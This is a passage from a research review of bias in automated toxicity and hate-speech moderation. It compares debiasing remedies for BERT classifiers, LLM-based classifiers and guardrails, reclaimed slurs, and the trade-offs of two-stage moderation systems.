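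Zhou and colleagues tested label correction only on dialect. They used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets in African American English as white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. This affected 954 of 8,260 toxic tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84 per cent of them on average.

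RoBERTa's false positive rate on tweets in African American English fell from 16.8 to 12.7 per cent, compared with 13.7 per cent after training on hard examples. F1 fell by less than a point, and part of that drop may reflect errors in the test labels. On a separate set of tweets by authors of known race, the gap in flagging rates between black and white authors narrowed from 5.4 to 3.7 points. With the filters, the gap was between 4.3 and 7.8 points.

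The result does not transfer directly to identity terms, because the correction assumes that a tweet keeps its meaning in the other dialect. Replacing one group with another changes a sentence's meaning, as Zhou and colleagues point out. They also warn against using their automatic translation in practice, partly because GPT-3 was probably trained on little African American English. For identity terms, someone would have to review the suspect labels, and none of these studies measured how much that would reduce false positives.

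### Finding shortcuts automatically

Weights and group DRO need to know which group each comment belongs to, at least during training. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, replace these labels with patterns that a language model finds. The process has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads training comments without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any comment.
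2. A program keeps the patterns that have a statistical association with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove a pattern without changing their correct label. If the classifier's toxicity score drops, the classifier was relying on the pattern.
4. For each remaining pattern, the program collects equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without it. It then retrains only the classifier's final layer on these balanced groups.

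On Civil Comments, the process found ten patterns. Six contained identity words, which together covered all of the dataset's eight main identities except men and women. Removing words for sexual orientation, along with any other patterns in the same comment, lowered BERT's toxicity score by an average of 49 percentage points. By comparison, the ten single words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of the identities.

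Worst-group accuracy, averaged over three seeds, rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent for BERT and from 55.7 to 72.1 for RoBERTa. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0. The worst-group results match the 70.1 per cent that earlier researchers achieved by retraining the final layer with hand-labelled groups. But Jo and colleagues list a version of final-layer retraining, with groups from the training data, that reached only 58.0 per cent, about the same as no remedy.

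BERT's worst group before treatment was toxic comments about Christians, and accuracy on that group could improve only if the model caught more abuse, so the headline result does not measure false positives. Ravuru and Srivastava give a fuller breakdown for another version, which uses the patterns in an ensemble with a discarded model. For all eight identities, this version was more accurate on harmless comments than ensembles based on simpler ways of finding patterns (by up to 6.1 points) and less accurate on toxic comments (by up to 5.9). It caught more of the toxic comments about Christians than ordinary BERT did (67 against 59 per cent), but its average accuracy over the 16 groups was almost the same (77.6 against 77.7 per cent), so it must have done worse on some of the others.

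The automatic search also does not determine whether a pattern is a legitimate reason for the label. The pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and the method balanced it like the identity words. A moderation team could read the ten patterns and remove this one before retraining, which is much less work than labelling the identities in hundreds of thousands of comments.

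## The remedies compared in one experiment, and with large language models

Most of the results so far come from separate experiments with different data, models and measures, so the remedies are hard to compare. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, which a team led from Saarland University released in September 2025 and revised in 2026, tests six remedies under the same conditions. It also covers penalties on the importance of identity words, and small language models that classify comments from a written instruction.

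### Six remedies on the same data

The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on Civil Comments and on a second dataset, Jigsaw. Both datasets draw on the same archive of comments, so using Jigsaw is closer to repeating the experiment on a new sample than to testing on another platform. The study measures bias by race (black and white people), gender (women and men) and religion (Christians, Muslims and Jews). Every comment mentions only one of the groups being compared, and they left out comments that refer to a group with a slur or an insult.

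This design compares groups only with each other, so it cannot show whether a model flags comments about black people and comments about white people more often than comments that mention no race.

The six remedies were:

- balancing the number of training comments about each group;
- balancing groups and labels together;
- identity swapping (counterfactual augmentation);
- dropout, which here switches off random parts of the network during training and does not hide words;
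- the attention entropy penalty;
- Causal-Debias, a training method meant to stop features with no causal link to the label, such as a group's name, from affecting the prediction.

All models trained on the same number of comments, so swapping had no advantage from extra data. The table shows BERT's results for race on Civil Comments. Each gap is the difference between the two groups' error rates, in percentage points. Individual unfairness is the average difference, also in percentage points, between the model's confidence in its prediction and its confidence in the same label after a swap.

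| Remedy | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 3.17 |
| Groups balanced | 79.3 | 0.25 | 10.5 | 3.79 |
| Groups and labels balanced | 78.0 | 2.42 | 10.6 | 4.43 |
| Identity swapping | 76.8 | 5.88 | 18.5 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 78.5 | 0.78 | 10.8 | 3.43 |
| Attention entropy | 79.2 | 0.99 | 11.7 | 2.95 |
| Causal-Debias | 78.8 | 3.90 | 8.0 | 3.83 |

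Swapping made BERT much less sensitive to the identity word but widened the gap between its error rates for the two groups. The experiment also included RoBERTa, and versions of both models trained on all three types of bias at once. Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, swapping lowered individual unfairness for race and widened the false positive gap. It widened the false negative gap in seven of them.

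A likely reason is that comments about different groups differ in more than the identity word. Suppose harmless comments about group A mention crime more often than those about group B, which adds 0.5 to their average logit. An ordinary model can cancel this out by giving A's name an effect 0.5 lower than B's. Harmless comments about the two groups then score about the same, but swapping the names changes the logit by 0.5. After training on swapped copies, the two names have the same effect, so swapping them no longer changes the logit, but harmless comments about A now score 0.5 higher on average than those about B. The study did not test this explanation.

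Swapping did better on the other types of bias. For religion, it improved all four of BERT's bias measures (the fourth is the gap in accuracy) but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The false negative gap fell from 30.9 to 24.1. With three groups, this gap is a sum of distances from the average, so it is not comparable with the figures for race. For gender, swapping reduced the false negative gap from 12.0 to 7.6 but raised the false positive gap from 0.03 to 2.00. No remedy improved every measure for race or for gender.

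The attention entropy penalty had small and mixed effects. For race, it lowered individual unfairness slightly but widened both error gaps. For religion, it narrowed both gaps but raised individual unfairness from 1.27 to 1.58. Across the twelve combinations of four models and three types of bias, it lowered individual unfairness in two on Civil Comments and six on Jigsaw.

After training with Causal-Debias, BERT was exactly as accurate for black people as for white people, yet its false positive rates differed by 3.9 points and its false negative rates by 8.0. Equal accuracy is therefore a poor test of fairness. The method's effect on individual unfairness also depended on the dataset. It reduced this unfairness for gender in all four models on Civil Comments but in none on Jigsaw, and for religion in one model on Civil Comments but in all four on Jigsaw.

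### Which differences are large enough to matter

The accuracies in the table correspond to whole numbers of test comments, which suggests that the researchers trained each model only once. A later experiment in the same study averages three runs and gives ordinary BERT a false positive gap of 1.04 for race, a false negative gap of 8.9 and an individual unfairness of 3.64. In the table, dropout and attention entropy mostly changed the results by no more than these figures differ from those in the first row.

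Chance in the test sample also affects the measured gaps. Even if a model's real false positive rate is 5 per cent for both groups, the rates measured on 1,500 harmless comments per group will typically differ by about 0.8 points. Ordinary BERT's false positive gap of 0.03 points for gender was therefore partly luck, and the measured gap was unsurprisingly wider with all six remedies. The gap of 5.88 points after swapping for race is far too large to be due to chance, and the pattern recurred in every model.

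### Importance penalties tuned for fairness

The Saarland team next added a penalty on the importance of identity words to the training loss, and measured importance with several explanation methods. They tried a wide range of penalty strengths α, from 0.01 to 100 for most methods, and chose the one with the highest harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness on validation data:

H = 2 × accuracy × fairness / (accuracy + fairness)

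Fairness here is 100 minus one of the bias measures. At an accuracy of 79 and a fairness of 96, losing one point of accuracy cancels out a gain of about 1.5 points of fairness, so the rule favours penalties that reduce accuracy only slightly.

Penalties tuned in this way substantially narrowed the false negative gap for all three types of bias. They also lowered individual unfairness for race and narrowed the accuracy gap for gender. Most of the penalties reduced accuracy slightly or not at all. The most reliable measures of importance were attention and input × gradient, which multiplies a word's vector by the gradient of the prediction. Dimanov and colleagues (2020) had found that such penalties could worsen both accuracy and fairness. The Saarland team think the results differ because the penalties in that study were tuned for accuracy alone.

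The study gives exact figures for Integrated Gradients, which averages a word's gradients over several steps between a blank input and the real text. These are the results for race with the better of its two versions:

| Measure used for tuning | Ordinary BERT | With penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 1.63 | 3.34 | −0.4 |
| False positive gap | 1.04 | 3.34 | −0.4 |
| False negative gap | 8.85 | 2.14 | −1.0 |
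| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | −0.6 |

The penalty removed three quarters of the false negative gap but tripled the false positive gap, even when the researchers tuned it to reduce the false positive gap. The method was too resource-intensive to test on other types of bias. For all the penalties, the researchers chose α separately for each measure, so the best figures for two measures can come from two different models, and a platform would have to choose one.

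The researchers also tried penalising only the gender words "he", "him", "his", "she" and "her", while measuring bias with the full list of 222 words for each gender. This reduced bias slightly less than penalising the full list, but it also lowered accuracy less. The result is more encouraging than Attanasio and colleagues' result for unlisted terms, but pronouns may be a favourable case, because they are very common and closely related to the other gender words, and there are no equivalent words for religions or ethnic groups.

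Combining the input × gradient penalty with swapping reduced individual unfairness for race to about 0.001, compared with 0.55 for swapping alone and 1.47 for one version of the penalty alone. But the study does not report accuracy or error gaps for the combinations, so it is unclear whether the combined models are usable.

### Why explanations did not identify the fairest model

The researchers tested whether a developer could find the fairest of several candidate models by choosing the one in which identity words have the least importance. They used seven versions of each encoder, the ordinary one and the six with remedies. They ranked the versions by the average importance of identity words in up to 500 validation comments, and compared this with their ranking by individual unfairness on the test set.

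Some explanation methods ranked the models well for one type of bias, but none consistently ranked them as well as swapping the identity terms in the validation comments did.

The team suggest that a remedy changes the importance scores as well as the bias, which makes scores from different models hard to compare. Suppose identity words have an average importance of 0.2 in model A and 0.4 in model B, while swapping them changes A's predictions by four points and B's by two. Within each model, the comments whose identity words have higher importance may well be the more biased ones. But someone who chose the model with the lower average would choose A, which is twice as sensitive to swaps.

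The gaps in error rates were even harder to predict. Neither the explanations nor the gaps measured on the validation comments ranked the models by their test gaps better than chance. A developer who picks the model with the smallest false positive gap on 500 comments may therefore be picking one whose gap is small only by chance.

### Small language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a comment without fine-tuning, given a prompt that defines toxicity and asks for a yes or no. The Saarland team tried this with 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. In some tests they also instructed the model not to rely on stereotypes or biases about the type of group in question. Each cell gives the Civil Comments result for race, then religion.

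| Model | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 78.4 / 85.9 | 0.5 / 5.8 | 10.0 / 30.9 | 3.2 / 1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.6 / 77.5 | 7.1 / 21.1 | 13.3 / 5.2 | 2.6 / 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, fairness instruction | 70.4 / 80.5 | 4.3 / 4.7 | 11.1 / 5.1 | 2.0 / 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.3 / 66.3 | 8.2 / 42.1 | 4.7 / 3.0 | 3.3 / 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, fairness instruction | 66.5 / 73.9 | 8.0 / 28.6 | 8.8 / 7.5 | 2.5 / 3.2 |

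With the plain prompt, both Qwen models had much larger false positive gaps than BERT, and the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The accuracy comparison is not quite fair, because BERT was trained on thousands of comments labelled by the same annotators, while the Qwen models had only a general definition.

The fairness instruction lowered individual unfairness for every language model in the study, including a small Llama model, and for every type of bias and dataset. But it did not always make error rates more equal across groups. On the Jigsaw comments about religion, it cut Qwen3-4B's false positive gap from 17.4 to 3.1 but raised the false negative gap from 5.9 to 26.7. Adding labelled examples to the prompt, one toxic and one harmless per group, made both Qwen models more sensitive to swaps on Civil Comments.

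The models were also poor at detecting their own bias. When prompted to report whether stereotypes had influenced its predictions about race, Qwen3-4B answered yes for 86 of 4,000, and these were less sensitive to identity swaps than the rest. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B was better at detecting bias in the same predictions. But flagging the half of the predictions with the largest gradients for identity words separated biased from unbiased ones far more clearly.

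### The same sentence about seven groups

These were small models by the standards of 2026, and the study left out models that reason step by step before answering. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four newer models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck, so none can have flagged more than about a tenth of its harmless sentences. Röttger and colleagues' two BERT models misclassified 41 and 79 per cent of the neutral statements about groups, so false alarms on such simple statements have become much rarer.

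The identity term still affected the model's classifications. Wang and Song inserted each of the seven group names into 325 hateful sentence templates and counted the templates for which the classification varied by group.

| Model | Hateful templates with inconsistent verdicts | Extra missed hate against women |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
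| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | no clear difference |

Most of the inconsistency came from hate against women. Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you" but detected the same sentence about trans people. Its stated reasons were that the first expressed personal dislike of an individual and the second expressed hostility towards a group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women. A model's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its decision, but they show how a moderator reading them would see the case.

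Some of these sentences are not clearly hate speech. A threat to murder "that woman" could come from a personal quarrel, and a human reader might also hesitate to call it hate speech. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which insults women as a group and does not have this ambiguity.

Adding HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt did not solve the problem, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's extra misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Both drops are small enough to be due to chance. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of its explanations for these verdicts cited the absence of immigrants from the list. A written policy can therefore widen the gap for groups it omits without closing the gaps for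 groups it includes.

Sending only uncertain cases to human moderators would not reliably catch such errors either, because MiniMax's reported confidence was at least 0.9 for 84 per cent of its mistakes. The audit used four inexpensive models from Chinese companies and short English sentences from a public test, so results may differ for other models and real posts.

### Over-flagging without an obvious trigger

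Real comments also expose false alarms that HateCheck was not designed to find. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested the older model GPT-4o on harmless comments from three datasets, including Civil Comments. About half of its false positives contained no offensive term. The false-positive rate was lower for these comments than for those with offensive terms, but they are so common (95 per cent of the harmless Civil Comments in the sample) that even a low rate produces many errors.

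Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to imagine who had written each of these comments and in what situation, to find out what the models associated with them. The imagined scenarios introduced politics, conspiracy and debate more strongly for wrongly flagged comments than for correctly passed ones. They also introduced women more than men. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer errors than the two weaker models but showed stronger associations. An imagined scenario is only indirect evidence of why a model flagged a comment, but adding a topic in front of a comment did change how often the models flagged it, so the topic has some effect of its own. A list of identity terms would not help with errors like these.

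In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrails and HateBERT on sentences from web pages. Guardrails are language models trained to screen the text that goes into or comes out of a chatbot, and HateBERT is a BERT model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table gives the percentage of sentences each model flagged.

| Model | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
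|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

HateBERT looks perfectly fair here only because it flagged almost nothing. The differences for the guardrails do not isolate the effect of the identity term, because the comparison used only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged. One of these filters is a list of sexual words, so the sampled sentences about women may contain more sexual content.

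Two annotators judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3 per cent of those the guardrails flagged. They were deciding whether to remove text from a collection used to train language models, so the figure does not show that nine in ten flags were wrong by a platform's rules. Some of the sentences that an annotator wanted to keep were advertisements for sex work. The researchers had also deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

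### Reclaimed slurs

Slurs fall outside the definition of an identity term, but they account for many of the remaining false alarms about identity groups, including most of GLM-5.3-Flash's errors on harmless sentences about black people. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems, four of them general models such as GPT-4o and four built for moderation, on 300 posts that each contain one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, assuming that the writer belonged to that community.

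Agreement between the systems and the annotators was poor. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word it was at or below zero for nearly every system and never above 0.04. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right more often than almost all of those tested. Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general ones, and one of them, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

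Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. Most of the systems that accept such instructions improved, but two got worse. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved most, with its F1 for reclaimed use rising from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so a platform using it would risk missing more real abuse. The models often repeated the wording of the definitions in their explanations, whichever verdict they gave.

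These systems are older than those in Wang and Song's audit, and newer models may do better. But part of the difficulty will remain, because the annotators could assume that the writer belonged to the group, while a moderation system usually sees only the text.

### Why platforms still have a use for small encoders

If large language models avoid most of BERT's false alarms on simple sentences, we might expect platforms to replace BERT altogether, and this shift has partly begun. Google is phasing out its Perspective service, which many earlier studies used as a benchmark, and Chance and Chang see this as part of a wider move to large language models.

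The main obstacle is the number of posts. *CoPE* (2025) points out that a platform earns very little from each post but has to check all of them, and that users expect their posts to appear at once. A slow classifier either delays publication or runs after people have seen the abuse. The system *CoPE* describes is itself a language model with 9 billion parameters, small for its kind but about 80 times the size of BERT-base.

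BERT and its relatives are encoders, which process all the words of a text in parallel and produce a score in one step. A generative language model writes its answer one token at a time. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) concludes that checking every post with a large model is often too slow and expensive. It describes systems in which small, fast classifiers handle most posts and language models handle the difficult ones, such as sarcasm or harassment that depends on context.

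Developers are still building new encoders for this role. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one that is competitive with language-model guardrails 23 to 90 times its size, handles up to 16 times as many texts in the same time, and responds up to 17 times faster. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) recommends using a similar encoder first and a larger model for uncertain cases. It finds that large models are still better at judging chatbot responses, working across languages and handling ambiguous texts that need more context. Both encoders screen conversations with chatbots, so their results may not apply to social media comments.

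The advantage of specialised models may be shrinking. In tests by *BELLS-O* (2026), a general language model with only 3 billion parameters detected 92.9 per cent of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of harmless ones. The best specialised system detected 94.9 per cent and wrongly flagged under 1 per cent. The general model took more than 430 milliseconds per text, while the leading specialised systems took less than 250, and *BELLS-O* concludes that speed is now the practical reason to specialise. This supports BERT only indirectly, because several of the specialised systems are also language models with billions of parameters.

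The encoder's bias can also cause harm in a two-stage system. Suppose the system publishes comments that the encoder scores below 0.2, removes those above 0.95 and sends the rest to a language model. The language model can correct the mistake if a harmless comment with the word "gay" scores 0.6, but a hateful comment about women that scores 0.1 goes online without a second check. Lowering the 0.2 threshold would send more such comments to the language model, at a higher cost, but a model like Hy4 might then classify them as personal dislike rather than hate.
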